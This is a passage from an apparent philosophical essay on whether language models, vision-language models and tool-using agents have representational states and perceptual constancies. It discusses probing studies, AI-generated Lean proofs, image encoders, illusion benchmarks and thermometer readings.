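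The same last-digit feature was active in some surprising places, including a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model had to predict the year of publication, 1995, and it apparently added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model was using the feature to add. The interpretability company Goodfire found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the model seems to convert August to 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert the result back to February.

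These results are good evidence that the models have reusable machinery for addition. It is less clear that the machinery is about numbers rather than *numerals*, the written signs for them. A last digit belongs to the numeral, since the same number can have a different last digit in another notation. We can adapt the constancy test for text to distinguish numbers from numerals. In hexadecimal, a notation with sixteen digits that programmers use, "36" stands for 54 and "59" stands for 89. Their sum is 143, or 8F in hexadecimal.

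| Prompt | Correct answer | Answer from a habit with decimal digits |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 95 |
| XXXVI + LIX, in Roman numerals | XCV | None |
| 36 + 59, in hexadecimal | 8F | 95 |

A state that tracks the number would be the same for "36" and "XXXVI" but different for "36" in hexadecimal, where it means 54. To show that a model meets the constancy criterion, a researcher would have to find this pattern in the model's activity. Three correct answers would not be enough, because the model might use a separate method for each notation. Even if the researcher found the pattern, no number would have caused the state. The state would have the right role across notations, which is perhaps all that anyone's state for 36 has.

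### A program can be run

Code is different because a computer can run it. Suppose a programmer writes a function called "add" that subtracts its second input from its first. The name suggests that add(7, 2) will return 9, but it returns 5, as anyone can check by running it. The result doesn't depend on what programmers usually mean by "add", so code makes it easy to produce many cases in which the facts differ from what the words suggest.

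Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested whether a model trained only to predict tokens develops internal states that match a program's execution. They used programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a simulated robot around a grid, in this case 8 squares by 8. The programs used five commands, which move the robot forward, turn it left, turn it right, put down a marker, and pick up a marker.

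The training text contained 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands. Five pairs of grids preceded each program, and each pair showed the robot's world before and after the program ran. The text never showed the grid between two commands. A model with 350 million parameters, trained from scratch on this text, learned to write programs for new pairs of grids, and 92.4% of its programs were correct.

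Accuracy stayed at around 10% for the first half of training, while the model often repeated itself. It rose to 25% over the next quarter as the model's programs became more varied, then to over 90% in the last quarter. Since every training program had at least six commands, the model couldn't have memorised the shorter programs that some tests required.

As the model wrote each command, the researchers used probes to read the robot's position relative to its start, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The probes' combined accuracy rose along with the model's ability to write correct programs. But the model's activity might contain only a list of the commands so far, and a probe trained on the right answers might have learned to work out for itself where they lead.

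Jin and Rinard's control for this is ingenious. They kept the model's activity the same, changed what the commands mean, and trained new probes to read the state of the robot under the new meanings. If the activity contains only a list of commands, the new meanings should be about as easy to read as the old ones. The "flip" version swaps left and right. The "adversarial" version reassigns every command. Here is what happens when a robot that starts out facing east runs "move, turn right, move" with no obstacles in the way:

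| Meanings | What the robot does | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Moves, turns right, moves | One square east and one south, facing south |
| Flip | Moves, turns left, moves | One square east and one north, facing north |
| Adversarial | Turns left, moves, turns left | One square north, facing west |

The new meanings were harder to read with all three kinds of probe. The figures are percentage accuracies for the robot's current state.

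| Meanings | Linear probe | Small network | Slightly larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2 | 79.1 | 82.3 |
| Flip | 57.3 | 76.7 | 80.6 |
| Adversarial | 53.1 | 66.7 | 76.1 |

Jin and Rinard conclude that the model's states contain more than a list of commands. The adversarial results support this conclusion, especially with the two simpler probes. The largest probe lost only 1.7 points under the flip, but this is weak evidence against the conclusion, because a probe that can read the robot's real path can often work out its mirror image. The evidence that the model also represents future states is weaker. Two commands ahead, the largest probe scored 77.3%, barely above the 75.6% from assuming nothing will change. One command ahead, it scored worse than the same assumption did.

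The experiment also did not include an intervention on the model's activity, such as changing the robot's represented position to see whether the next command changed accordingly. Researchers made this kind of change to the represented discs in Othello-GPT. So the study shows, with an unusually good control, that the information is present in the model's activity, but not that the model uses it.

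Bender and Koller had already allowed that a learner might get meaning from programs paired with tests if its developers equipped it to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard's model was not equipped to do this and only predicted tokens. But the pairs of grids gave it some information about what programs do, so its success isn't evidence about what a model can learn from code without examples of its results.

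A model with a perfect grasp of Karel would still only understand an abstract robot. Running a program on a real computer is a physical event, and the program's text may not determine the result. The expression "7 / 2" gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3. A model that reads the expression without being told the version faces the same underdetermination as one that reads "I grew up in Paris". It could be right about what the expression gives under one version's rules and wrong about what a particular computer produced.

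### What the new proofs are evidence for

AI systems have now solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 results on 6 October 2026. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Some of the proofs, including that one, came with versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

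Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. His *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each proved days later that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

Copying can't explain a proof that nobody had written. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, told Aaronson that its proof introduces a completely new code. Blind search can't explain it either, because an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 symbols, and these proofs are far longer. Something in the systems must narrow the search enormously. Internal states that represent mathematical structure are the obvious candidate, but success alone doesn't show what those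 states are.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a weaker case for originality but a better documented one. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete Lean proof in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt, in which 1,000 agents worked without internet access or direction from a researcher. They received 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas already proved in the earlier project. They finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long as the first. Even with this help, they still had to construct steps that Lean would accept.

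### What a proof checker adds

A checker's standard doesn't depend on anyone's approval. Lean will reject a proof with a gap even if every human rater mistakenly likes it. Training that rewards accepted proofs would therefore favour states that help a model reason validly, and would avoid the problem of raters who share a misconception about Sydney. Mathematics and code may be the subjects where a text-only model's training can come closest to selecting for truth.

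The Lean proof checker doesn't guarantee that a theorem is the one people wanted, so people still have to check the definitions. Suppose someone formalises Fermat's Last Theorem but mistakenly requires n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No number meets that condition, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

People can also confuse what a checker lets *them* know with what it shows about the model. Burge considered the first issue in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a program to check more cases than anybody could by hand. Some philosophers concluded that mathematics had become partly experimental, but Burge disagreed. Duede and Davey explain in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that,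 on his view, the program merely automated human forms of mathematical reasoning, so Appel and Haken could know the theorem a priori by relying on it.

Burge later corrected his view to recognize that a hearer has to perceive other people's words first. The same correction presumably applies to a computer's output, which would make the warrant partly empirical.

Duede and Davey accept Burge's verdict on the four-colour program but argue that it doesn't extend to language models, because nobody can see that an opaque network is automating human reasoning. They say that adding a checker that automates human proof-checking solves this, even if the network stays opaque. This seems right, but it makes the model's own beliefs irrelevant. Once Lean has verified a proof, a mathematician can rely on it without supposing that the model believed or understood any of it, just as nobody supposes that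 the four-colour program believed the four-colour theorem.

An assessor can learn more from the checker by watching how a model uses it. Suppose a researcher adds a plausible but false lemma to a list of statements to prove. A system that only produces likely proof text might keep submitting variations after each rejection. One that treats the lemma as a claim about numbers should start to doubt it, look for a counterexample, and then withdraw anything it had derived from the lemma. Probes could show whether its internal state for the lemma changed before it wrote that the lemma was false.

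### From theorems to physical things

A system can have excellent beliefs about mathematics but poor beliefs about physical things. The sum 36 + 59 = 95 is true of numbers, but pouring 36 millilitres of water into 59 millilitres of alcohol gives less than 95 millilitres of liquid, because the two pack together more closely than either does alone. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't establish whether volumes of these liquids add up.

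Theorems in mathematical physics have the same limit. OpenAI's October results included one about entanglement in certain two-dimensional quantum systems. It proves what must be true of any system that fits the mathematical description, but only an experiment could show that a particular piece of material fits it.

Stanley's longest day is a simpler case. Ignoring small corrections, the number of hours of daylight at latitude φ is

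hours = (2/15) × arccos(−tan φ × tan δ)

where the arccosine is in degrees and δ is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead at noon. In late December δ is about −23.4°. For Stanley's true latitude, −52°, the formula gives about 16.5 hours. For +52°, it gives about 7.5. A model that had the wrong hemisphere could derive the formula, prove it in Lean and calculate without a slip, and still be nine hours out.

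## Judging vision-language models with separately trained image encoders

Unlike a text-only model, a vision-language model can receive a photograph of the noon sun over Stanley. The photograph depends on light from the scene, regardless of what anyone believes about the scene, so the constancy criterion applies to such a model much as it applies to an animal with eyes. But often one network processes the image and another, which learned mostly from text, writes the answer, so either network could have a constancy that the other lacks.

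### How developers join the parts

*Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, describes a common design with three parts:

1. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors.
2. A connecting layer, also called a projector or adapter, converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for its tokens.
3. The language model takes the converted vectors as part of its prompt and writes text.

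Developers often train the encoder first, on images paired with captions. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. As Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, its training makes the vector for each image similar to the vector for its own caption and dissimilar to those for other captions. If *sᵢⱼ* is the similarity between image *i* and caption *j*, training raises (in simplified form) the probability

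*P*(caption *i* | image *i*) = exp(*sᵢᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sᵢⱼ*)

Suppose a photograph of a red mug has a similarity of 2 with its own caption and 0 with two others. The probability assigned to its own caption is 7.39/9.39, or about 0.79. If training raises the first similarity to 3, that probability rises to 0.91.

Training the encoder to match images with captions favors some constancies. People write "a red mug" under pictures of mugs in sun and in shade, so a state that stays the same when the light changes helps match both kinds of picture to the caption. But few captions mention how tall the mug is or how far away the camera was, so this training puts much less pressure on the encoder to represent size.

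The connecting layer can be very simple. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) describes a system that kept both the language model and the visual model fixed and trained only linear layers between them. Other developers go on to train more of the system. Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) write in *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* that in most model families, the larger versions have a larger language model but nearly the same encoder.

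The alternative is to train one network on images and text together from the start. Google described its first Gemini models this way in 2023. But companies don't always disclose the design, and Coelho Mollo and Millière could only guess how GPT-4 processes images. Outsiders can't probe or retrain the parts of a closed model, so they can only test how it behaves.

### Two posts, one image height

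A 2 m post 20 m away and a 1 m post 10 m away both fill about 5.7 degrees of view:

2 × arctan(1/20) = 2 × arctan(0.5/10) ≈ 5.7°

Suppose an object's height in a photograph, in pixels, is 1,000 times its actual height divided by its distance from the camera. A 2 m post at 20 m and a 1 m post at 10 m are then both 100 pixels tall. If the 2 m post moves to 10 m, its image grows to 200 pixels. A system with size constancy should report heights of 2 m, 1 m and 2 m for these three cases, although the image heights are 100, 100 and 200 pixels.

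The horizon could supply the missing information. If the ground is flat and the camera is level and 1.5 m up, the horizon crosses every object at a height of 1.5 m. So

height = 1.5 m × (image height of the post) / (image distance from its base to the horizon)

| Scene | Image height | Base to horizon | Horizon rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m post at 20 m | 100 pixels | 75 pixels | 2 m |
| 1 m post at 10 m | 100 pixels | 150 pixels | 1 m |
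| 2 m post at 10 m | 200 pixels | 150 pixels | 2 m |
| 1 m post at 10 m, on a 0.5 m box that looks like part of the ground | 100 pixels | 100 pixels | 1.5 m |

The last row describes an illusion that the rule predicts, like the dark surface that looks white once the card is removed. A model that used the horizon would overestimate this post's height by half, while one that relied on another cue would make a different mistake or none.

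If a vision-language model gets the posts wrong, the fault could lie in any of the three parts, and an assessor can look for it in the order in which the picture travels:

1. Does some state in the encoder follow the post's real height and not its image height?
2. Does that information survive the connecting layer?
3. Does the language model use it, or does it answer from what text makes likely?

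A probe can address the first two questions, but only if it's simple enough. An encoder might register image height and distance separately, and a powerful probe could multiply the two, in which case the constancy would belong to the probe rather than the encoder. Even a simple probe can't settle the third question, because a model may not use what a probe can read, as Millière and Buckner (2024) stress in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*.

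Posts are useful for the third question because they have no standard height. Doors have one, so if the two objects were a real door and a half-size stage prop, a model's answer of "2 m" for both might come only from what people write about doors.

### Constancy scores for whole models

*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 155 models on ConstancyBench, the largest direct test. The test consists mostly of photographs and videos, with some material from classic psychology experiments. The paper gives the number of experiments as 236 in its abstract and 253 in its methods section. The table shows average accuracy for each constancy, and the accuracy that the researchers' fitted lines predict for models with 10 and 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights).

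| Constancy | Average accuracy | Predicted at 10 billion | Predicted at 100 billion | Variation that model size explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 72% | 72% | 82% | 11% |
| Colour | 59% | 59% | 69% | 10% |
| Size | 58% | 58% | 71% | 31% |

So a tenfold increase in parameters is associated with a gain of 10 to 13 percentage points, but models of the same size vary widely. The best systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored above 90%. Those two models date from 2024, so the averages are a poor guide to what leading models can do now.

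*Visual Room 2.0* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no such consistent gain in perception. On basic tasks like recognising an object's colour or shape, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 86.5% and GPT-5 scored 87%. This finding may be compatible with the earlier one. Naming the colour of an object in plain view needs little more than the encoder provides, whereas a constancy question often requires the model to relate an object to its surroundings, and a larger language model may be better at that.

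That possibility is also the main weakness of ConstancyBench as evidence about perception, because it tests whole models and never the encoder alone. If a photograph shows one car near the camera and another far off, a model can correctly answer that they are about the same size because cars usually are. It can also answer that a plate seen at an angle is round because most plates are. Sun, Wang and colleagues ask whether the models have a genuine invariance or only one that reflects the coverage of their training data. Testing the models on oval plates and half-size cars would help to answer that question.

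### Failures that begin in the encoder

Some failures do seem to start before the encoder's output reaches the language model. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2026) gave eleven models computer-generated pictures based on tests of human visual skills. People averaged about 96%, while no model averaged more than 56% on either the flat or the three-dimensional pictures. An encoder processes an image in patches, which are small squares, typically 14 by 14 pixels. Accuracy on one task fell sharply when the shapes shrank to about the size of a single patch, which suggests a limit in the encoder.

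The name of the "form constancy" task is a little misleading. The model had to find an exact match for a group of shapes among four options, three of which had slight changes in size, rotation or the like. This mainly tests whether a model notices small changes, but a constancy test should also check that it recognises the same shape after a large change. The scores also differed strangely between flat and three-dimensional pictures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 91% with flat pictures and 18% with three-dimensional ones, while a small Llama model got 22% and 90%, where chance is 25%. Neither model seems to have had a grasp of form that carried over from one kind of picture to the other.

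Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, located a failure more directly. Their Turing Eye Test contains pictures that people can read but that are hard to put into words: words hidden in detailed scenes, distorted three-dimensional characters, dot patterns like those in tests for colour blindness, and merged Chinese characters. All fifteen models scored at or near zero. The researchers then retrained one part of a model at a time, with these results on the first attempt at each picture:

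| Part retrained | Hidden words | Distorted characters | Dot patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Image encoder | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Connecting layer | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Language model | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

This is good evidence that the encoder was the obstacle. If its output had contained the hidden words in a usable form, retraining the language model should have helped.

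But the retrained encoder didn't do well on new tasks with a different visual style, and Gao and colleagues suspect that it had memorised patterns specific to the training tasks. In *The Percept-V Challenge*, Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues (2025) similarly found that gains from fine-tuning on simple perception problems barely carried over to related datasets. An encoder that can read distorted letters only in the style it was trained on lacks a constancy for letter shapes, because such a constancy would have to survive a change of style.

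### Whether the connecting layer loses the information

Gao and colleagues argue that the step from pictures to a text-like format discards geometry. Let *f*(*x*) be the encoder's output for picture *x* and *g* the connecting layer. If two pictures *x*₁ and *x*₂ satisfy

*g*(*f*(*x*₁)) = *g*(*f*(*x*₂))

then the language model receives the same input for both and can't reliably tell them apart, however long it reasons. If the 2 m post at 20 m and the 1 m post at 10 m produced the same vectors at this point, nothing later could recover the difference.

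The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that real connecting layers do this. Gao and colleagues assume that the layer brings pictures with the same general meaning close together, and their experiment gives some reason to doubt that the layer was the bottleneck. When they retrained the encoder and left the connecting layer unchanged, the model read most of the hidden words. The layer could evidently carry the information once the encoder supplied it in a suitable form.

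An earlier result also suggests that the connection needn't be a great obstacle. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo and colleagues joined an existing encoder to GPT-J, a text-only model, with a single linear layer. They reasoned that if both networks organise concepts similarly, a linear conversion should be enough to transfer what the encoder had extracted from an image. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that models joined this way often produce accurate captions.

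A caption is an easy test, though, because "a post in a field" is accurate for all of the photographs of posts. To show that information about size passes through the connecting layer, a researcher would have to train the same simple probe before and after that layer and compare how accurately it predicts the posts' heights.

### Whether the language model looks at the picture

Some benchmark questions don't require a picture. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) reports that GPT-4-Turbo, with its vision disabled, correctly answered 88% of questions about motion illusions. Random guessing would score 29% across the whole benchmark. The model had presumably read that figures of this type seem to move but don't.

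*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called VI-Probe to detect this. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal discs look unequal because one has large neighbours and the other small ones. VI-Probe includes versions of illusions like this one altered so that the correct answer changes, for example by making the discs really differ. It also includes control versions of the original and altered pictures without the misleading surroundings. A model scored a point only if it correctly answered both a question like "Are they the same?" and its opposite, "Are they different?"

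| GPT-5's accuracy | Original picture | Altered picture | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the illusion | 91.7% | 4.5% | 87.3 points |
| Control without the illusion | 96.6% | 52.2% | 44.3 points |

Random yes-or-no answers would score 25%, so GPT-5's 4.5% means that it kept giving the textbook answer when it was plainly false. The drop was 1.97 times as large with the illusion as without it. But its score on the controls also fell, to 52%, so it often missed a real difference even when no famous figure was present to prompt a textbook answer. Some Qwen models' scores, by contrast, dropped less on the illusions than on the controls, and Sun, Li and colleagues attribute these models' errors mainly to weak visual processing.

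The experiments by Anvekar and colleagues can also separate the language model's contribution from the encoder's, because they compare models that share nearly the same encoder. Each model had to match a celebrity's face to one of four options. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model scored 30% when the researchers blurred the images or added noise, while the largest scored 84%. Since the encoder hardly differed, its output must have contained enough information to match most of the faces, and the smallest model failed to use it. A larger language model did not make the system robust to restyling, however. When the researchers restyled the faces and kept only the layout, the largest model fell to 43%, against 89% for people.

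Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast sensitivity in multimodal large language models*, measured how faint a pattern could become before a model failed to detect it. For people, this limit depends on how fine the pattern is. Some models resembled people in how the limit varied with fineness and others in its overall level, but none in both. The estimates also changed considerably when the researchers rephrased the question. In models whose encoder processes the picture without the question, that change must arise after the encoder.

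Even a right answer may conceal a failure to see. Kanade and Ganu found perception errors in 29% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct answers to visual reasoning problems. They also saw GPT-4o's score on counting shapes rise from 23% to 42% when they offered multiple-choice options, which they take as a sign that it exploited cues in the options. But if there were four options, as in the form task, a model that knew 23.2% of the answers and guessed the rest would score

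0.232 + 0.768 × 0.25 = 0.424

so plain guessing accounts for the whole gain.

### Illusions as a sign of constancy

An illusion is good evidence of a constancy when a plausible rule predicts it. In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares on a chequerboard are the same grey on the page, but one appears to lie in a shadow and so looks lighter. A visual system that corrects for illumination would make this mistake. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal bars lie across a pair of converging lines, like sleepers on a railway track. The upper bar looks longer, and a common explanation is that the lines make it seem farther away, so the visual system corrects for the distance.

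Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Some drawings reversed the misleading elements, so that the illusion should favour the other side. Watanabe then counted only answers that picked a side and calculated

*D* = (answers for the illusion's side) / (all answers that name a side)

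A model that always says "left" gets a *D* of 0.5, because the reversal moves the illusion to the other side half of the time. These are the values after the prompt had told the model that the two things were really the same and asked how they looked:

| Illusion | Haiku 5.5, without extended thinking | Sonnet 5.5, with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Checker shadow | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Shepard tables (identical outlines drawn as tables in depth) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
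| Ebbinghaus | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Ponzo | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Sonnet's answers followed the shadow every time. They followed the apparent depth of the tables but not that of the Ponzo figure. A single rule for size and distance would probably have affected both. The case for lightness constancy in Sonnet therefore looks stronger than the case for size constancy.

Human illusions persist after people learn the truth, and the illusions persisted in the models too. But Watanabe concedes that the models may only have learned how people describe such figures. For five illusions, models usually reported the effect even in control drawings that don't produce it in people, so they must have recognised the type of figure. One of the five was the Kanizsa triangle, in which three notched discs seem to form the corners of a triangle that isn't there. Recognition is a less likely explanation for the checker shadow,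 because the answers changed sides when the drawing did. Still, a model that has learned the rule "the square in the shadow looks lighter" could find the shadow and apply the rule.

When Watanabe asked for the physical facts instead of how the drawings looked, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time, averaged over all the illusions. It could have access to something that people lack when they look at such figures, such as the actual grey on the page. It could also be repeating the stock answer, since the correct answer was always "the same" in the illusion drawings that compared two lengths, sizes or shades. The models did detect real differences of 10%, but in drawings without the illusion. Unlike Watanabe's set, VI-Probe includes illusions with a real difference in them, and GPT-5 failed badly on those. Nobody seems to have tried Sonnet 5.5 on VI-Probe.

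### Whether separate training matters

Human vision is fairly independent of what people know, so separate training alone doesn't show that a vision-language model is just two systems joined together. Someone who has measured the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion and knows they are equal still sees one as longer. Infants have perceptual constancies before they can talk. If a visual system had to learn together with language in order to represent anything, infants and frogs, the main examples for Burge's criterion, would not qualify.

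The unified models in the Turing Eye Test are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Show-o2, Bagel and Janus-Pro treat images and text more symmetrically than the usual design does, but all three scored zero, so a more unified design didn't solve the problem. The evidence is weak because a unified model may still start from a language model that learned from text.

What the encoder learned from seems more important than when it learned. A frog's visual system developed without captions, whereas CLIP's image encoder is trained to match images to them. This training places photographs of a real door and a half-size stage door near the same words, "a door", which pulls their vectors together. It therefore encourages the encoder to ignore the difference that size constancy has to preserve. For Burge, perception proper covers attributes like shape and colour but not categories like teacup. An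 encoder trained on captions learns the categories before the attributes.

Although captions shape the encoder's training, it processes new photographs without them, and its states then depend on light from the scene. Its training also rewards visual discriminations that help to tell one caption from another, such as "a tall post" from "a short post". The influence of captions is therefore a reason to test for each constancy separately, not to assume that there are none.

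Developers can also remove the influence by training an encoder on images alone. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, whose work Coelho Mollo and Millière cite, found that language models trained only on text and networks trained only on images have vectors similar enough in structure to convert linearly from one to the other. If an image-only encoder passed the test with the posts and a caption-trained one failed, the captions would have caused the failure. If both passed, it would be hard to see what had been lost through separate training.

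Coelho Mollo and Millière object to CLIP for a different reason. Their theory requires a model's states to have a function that concerns the world, and they see nothing in matching images to captions that would give CLIP's states such a function. They conclude, surprisingly, that a text-only model fine-tuned on human rankings may be in contact with the world while CLIP isn't. But they do find such a function in Othello-GPT, where tracking the board helps to predict moves, and tracking dogs similarly helps CLIP to match pictures with captions about dogs. They can reply that Othello has strict rules and captions don't, but most captions about dogs accompany pictures of dogs, so the difference seems to be one of degree.

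### A model trained on recorded lives

Suppose developers trained a model without captions, on everything that a person senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant called a *sensorigraph*, which records all of a person's sensory input and movements from birth. In their scenario, millions of people have one, and developers train a network, the S-model, to predict the next few seconds of a recording from what came before, much as a language model predicts the next token.

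The S-model would connect the word "dog" with barking, fur and the effort of holding a lead, but Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that this alone would connect its states to dogs. Like a language model, the S-model learns from data that other beings gathered through their own contact with the world. They think its data contain far more information about the world than text does, but treat this as a difference of degree.

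Judged by Burge's criterion, the S-model has a better case than that. Suppose the wearer walks 5 m towards one of the posts.

| Post | Image before | Image after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m post, from 20 m to 15 m | 100 pixels | 133 pixels |
| 1 m post, from 10 m to 5 m | 100 pixels | 200 pixels |

The two posts start with the same image height, and the recording includes the steps. A network that represented only image height would have to predict the same change for both. To predict the next few seconds correctly, it needs to distinguish the near post from the far one. Its training therefore pushes it towards size constancy, which training on captions mostly doesn't do. Accuracy against the recording is also a better standard of success than a rater's approval. If the wearer mistakes the far post for a near one, the light in the recording still changes as it would for a far post, so a prediction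 that repeats the mistake fails.

That makes it likely that the S-model would acquire constancies, but whether it *perceives* anything depends on where its input comes from. When it continues a recording by itself, each new input is its own previous prediction. No post causes the image, so at most it is imagining one. When somebody connects it live to a wearer's implant, the post in front of the wearer causes its input, and the same network could be in a state that is accurate or inaccurate about that post. An old recording is an intermediate case, because a post did cause the input, but perhaps years ago, as a star that has since burned out can cause what an astronomer sees tonight.

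Sensory data can therefore give a network the capacity to perceive, but the network exercises that capacity only when its input comes from something in the world. Unlike the wearer, the S-model also can't take a step to check its guess about the post, though it isn't obvious that perceiving requires this.

### Whether the part or the whole perceives

A vision-language model can perceive by means of its image encoder even if its language model has never received a raw pixel, provided that the encoder's outputs affect the rest of the model in the right way. Similarly, a person can see even though the part of the brain that handles speech doesn't respond to light.

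| Encoder | Language model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the post's real height | Uses it | The whole model has the constancy |
| Follows the post's real height | Ignores it and guesses | At most the encoder has it |
| Registers image height and horizon separately | Works out the real height | Depends on how it does so |
| Registers image height only | Guesses | Neither has it |

The second row might describe what happened inside GPT-5, if its encoder registered the altered discs and the language model overrode that information. VI-Probe can't confirm this because the researchers had no access to GPT-5's internal activity. With an open model, a researcher could change the encoder's state for height from 2 m to 1 m and check whether the answer changes to match.

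The third row is harder to judge. A surveyor who reads two angles off an instrument and calculates the height of a tower has inferred the height, not seen it. If a language model writes out the horizon rule and does the sum, it has also inferred the height, and only its encoder's registration of the image is sensory. If its early layers combine the two quantities automatically, whatever the prompt asks, the process looks more like part of a visual system that extends past the connecting layer. The developers' boundary between the parts doesn't settle where that system ends. A useful test is to tell the model, falsely, that all the posts are 1 m tall. An inferred height should change easily in response, while a perceived one should remain in the model's internal activity even if its answer agrees with the false claim.

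Chalmers raises a related puzzle about the boundary of the senses. Text and images both reach a model as sequences of binary numbers, and the model may process them in very similar ways. He lists three options: neither text-only models nor models that take images have sensory representations; both could have them, the text-only model when it is given an image file translated into text; or only a model that takes images has them, because images play a different role in it.

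We could use the posts to choose. Someone could type out the brightness of every pixel in the three photographs and give the numbers to a text-only model. Those numbers depend on light from the posts, like the entries in an automatic log, and not on anyone's description. If the model worked out from them that the posts were 2 m, 1 m and 2 m tall, and made the horizon rule's mistake about the post on the box, it would at least be recovering size from a sensory signal. The surveyor's question would then apply to it as well. If it could only say that the numbers looked like a picture, it would have the signal without the constancy, and so would an image encoder that did no better with the photographs.

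## Judging agents that read tool outputs and retrieved documents

If developers let a text-only model query a thermometer, the model's input depends on the temperature of the room, regardless of what anyone believes. The model is then an *agent*, a system that calls outside programs (*tools*) and chooses its next step based on what they return. Unlike the model that read a message about the Seine, it can get a new reading when the temperature changes.

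Some researchers already describe reading tool outputs as perception. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, uses "perception module" for the part of an agent that turns outside information into internal observations, and lists broken sensors among the causes of "perception hallucinations". By Burge's criterion, though, an agent that reads a thermometer perceives temperature only if the agent itself has a constancy for temperature, and the thermometer may already have done the processing this would require.

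### What each input depends on

| Input | What it depends on | What recovered the distal cause |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved news report of a flood | What the reporter believed when writing | The reporter |
| Instrument reading, "21.0 C" | The room now, if the sensor works and the reading is fresh | The sensor and the people who calibrated it |
| Program output, "3 tests failed" | The run that has just finished | Nothing, if the question is about the run itself |
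| Log entry, "07:02 motion in kitchen" | A past event in the kitchen | The motion detector |
| Screenshot of a thermostat app | The screen now, and the room only through the app | The agent's image encoder for the screen, the thermostat for the room |

Program output has the most direct link, but often only to the program that produced it. If the program calculates tomorrow's temperature from a forecast, its output is no better connected to the weather than the forecast.

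A new query can also return old information. *ChurnBench* (2026) describes the copies, precomputed totals and search indexes that sit between a company's agents and its databases. An agent might ask for a total now and receive one the system computed last Tuesday. The staleness of the answers depended on how often the system refreshed its copies and how fast the facts changed, not on how long ago the cache was built.

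### The thermometer has already solved the problem

A common kind of electronic thermometer measures the electrical resistance of a piece of platinum, which is roughly

resistance in ohms = 100 + 0.385 × temperature in °C

At 21 °C this gives 108.1 ohms. But the cable to the sensor has resistance too. A measurement of 108.1 ohms could come from a sensor in a room at 21 °C with almost no cable resistance, or from one in a room at 15.8 °C with a cable that adds 2 ohms. Engineers add a third wire so that the circuit can measure the cable's resistance and subtract it. The display then stays at 21.0 when someone fits a longer cable.

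The thermometer faces the same problem as an eye that receives the same light from two different surfaces, and it solves it in much the same way, with a second measurement. Few people would conclude that the thermometer perceives warmth. That is awkward for anyone who thinks both that a constancy is enough for perception and that design can give a device the function that evolution gives animals. It gives some support to Adams and Maher's view that a constancy represents only as part of a larger system that can correct itself.

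The agent receives "21.0 C" and has no cable resistance to subtract. All it has to decide is whether to believe the number.

A woman reading a dial thermometer is in a similar position. She has constancies for the dial, which looks round from any angle, but none for the air temperature, which she infers from the needle. The philosopher Fred Dretske asked in 1981 why people hear the doorbell and not the finger on the button, since the sound carries information about both. He answered that their experience represents the button only by way of the bell. The temperature seems to be related to the dial as the button is to the bell. The agent receives tokens, so it doesn't even see a dial.

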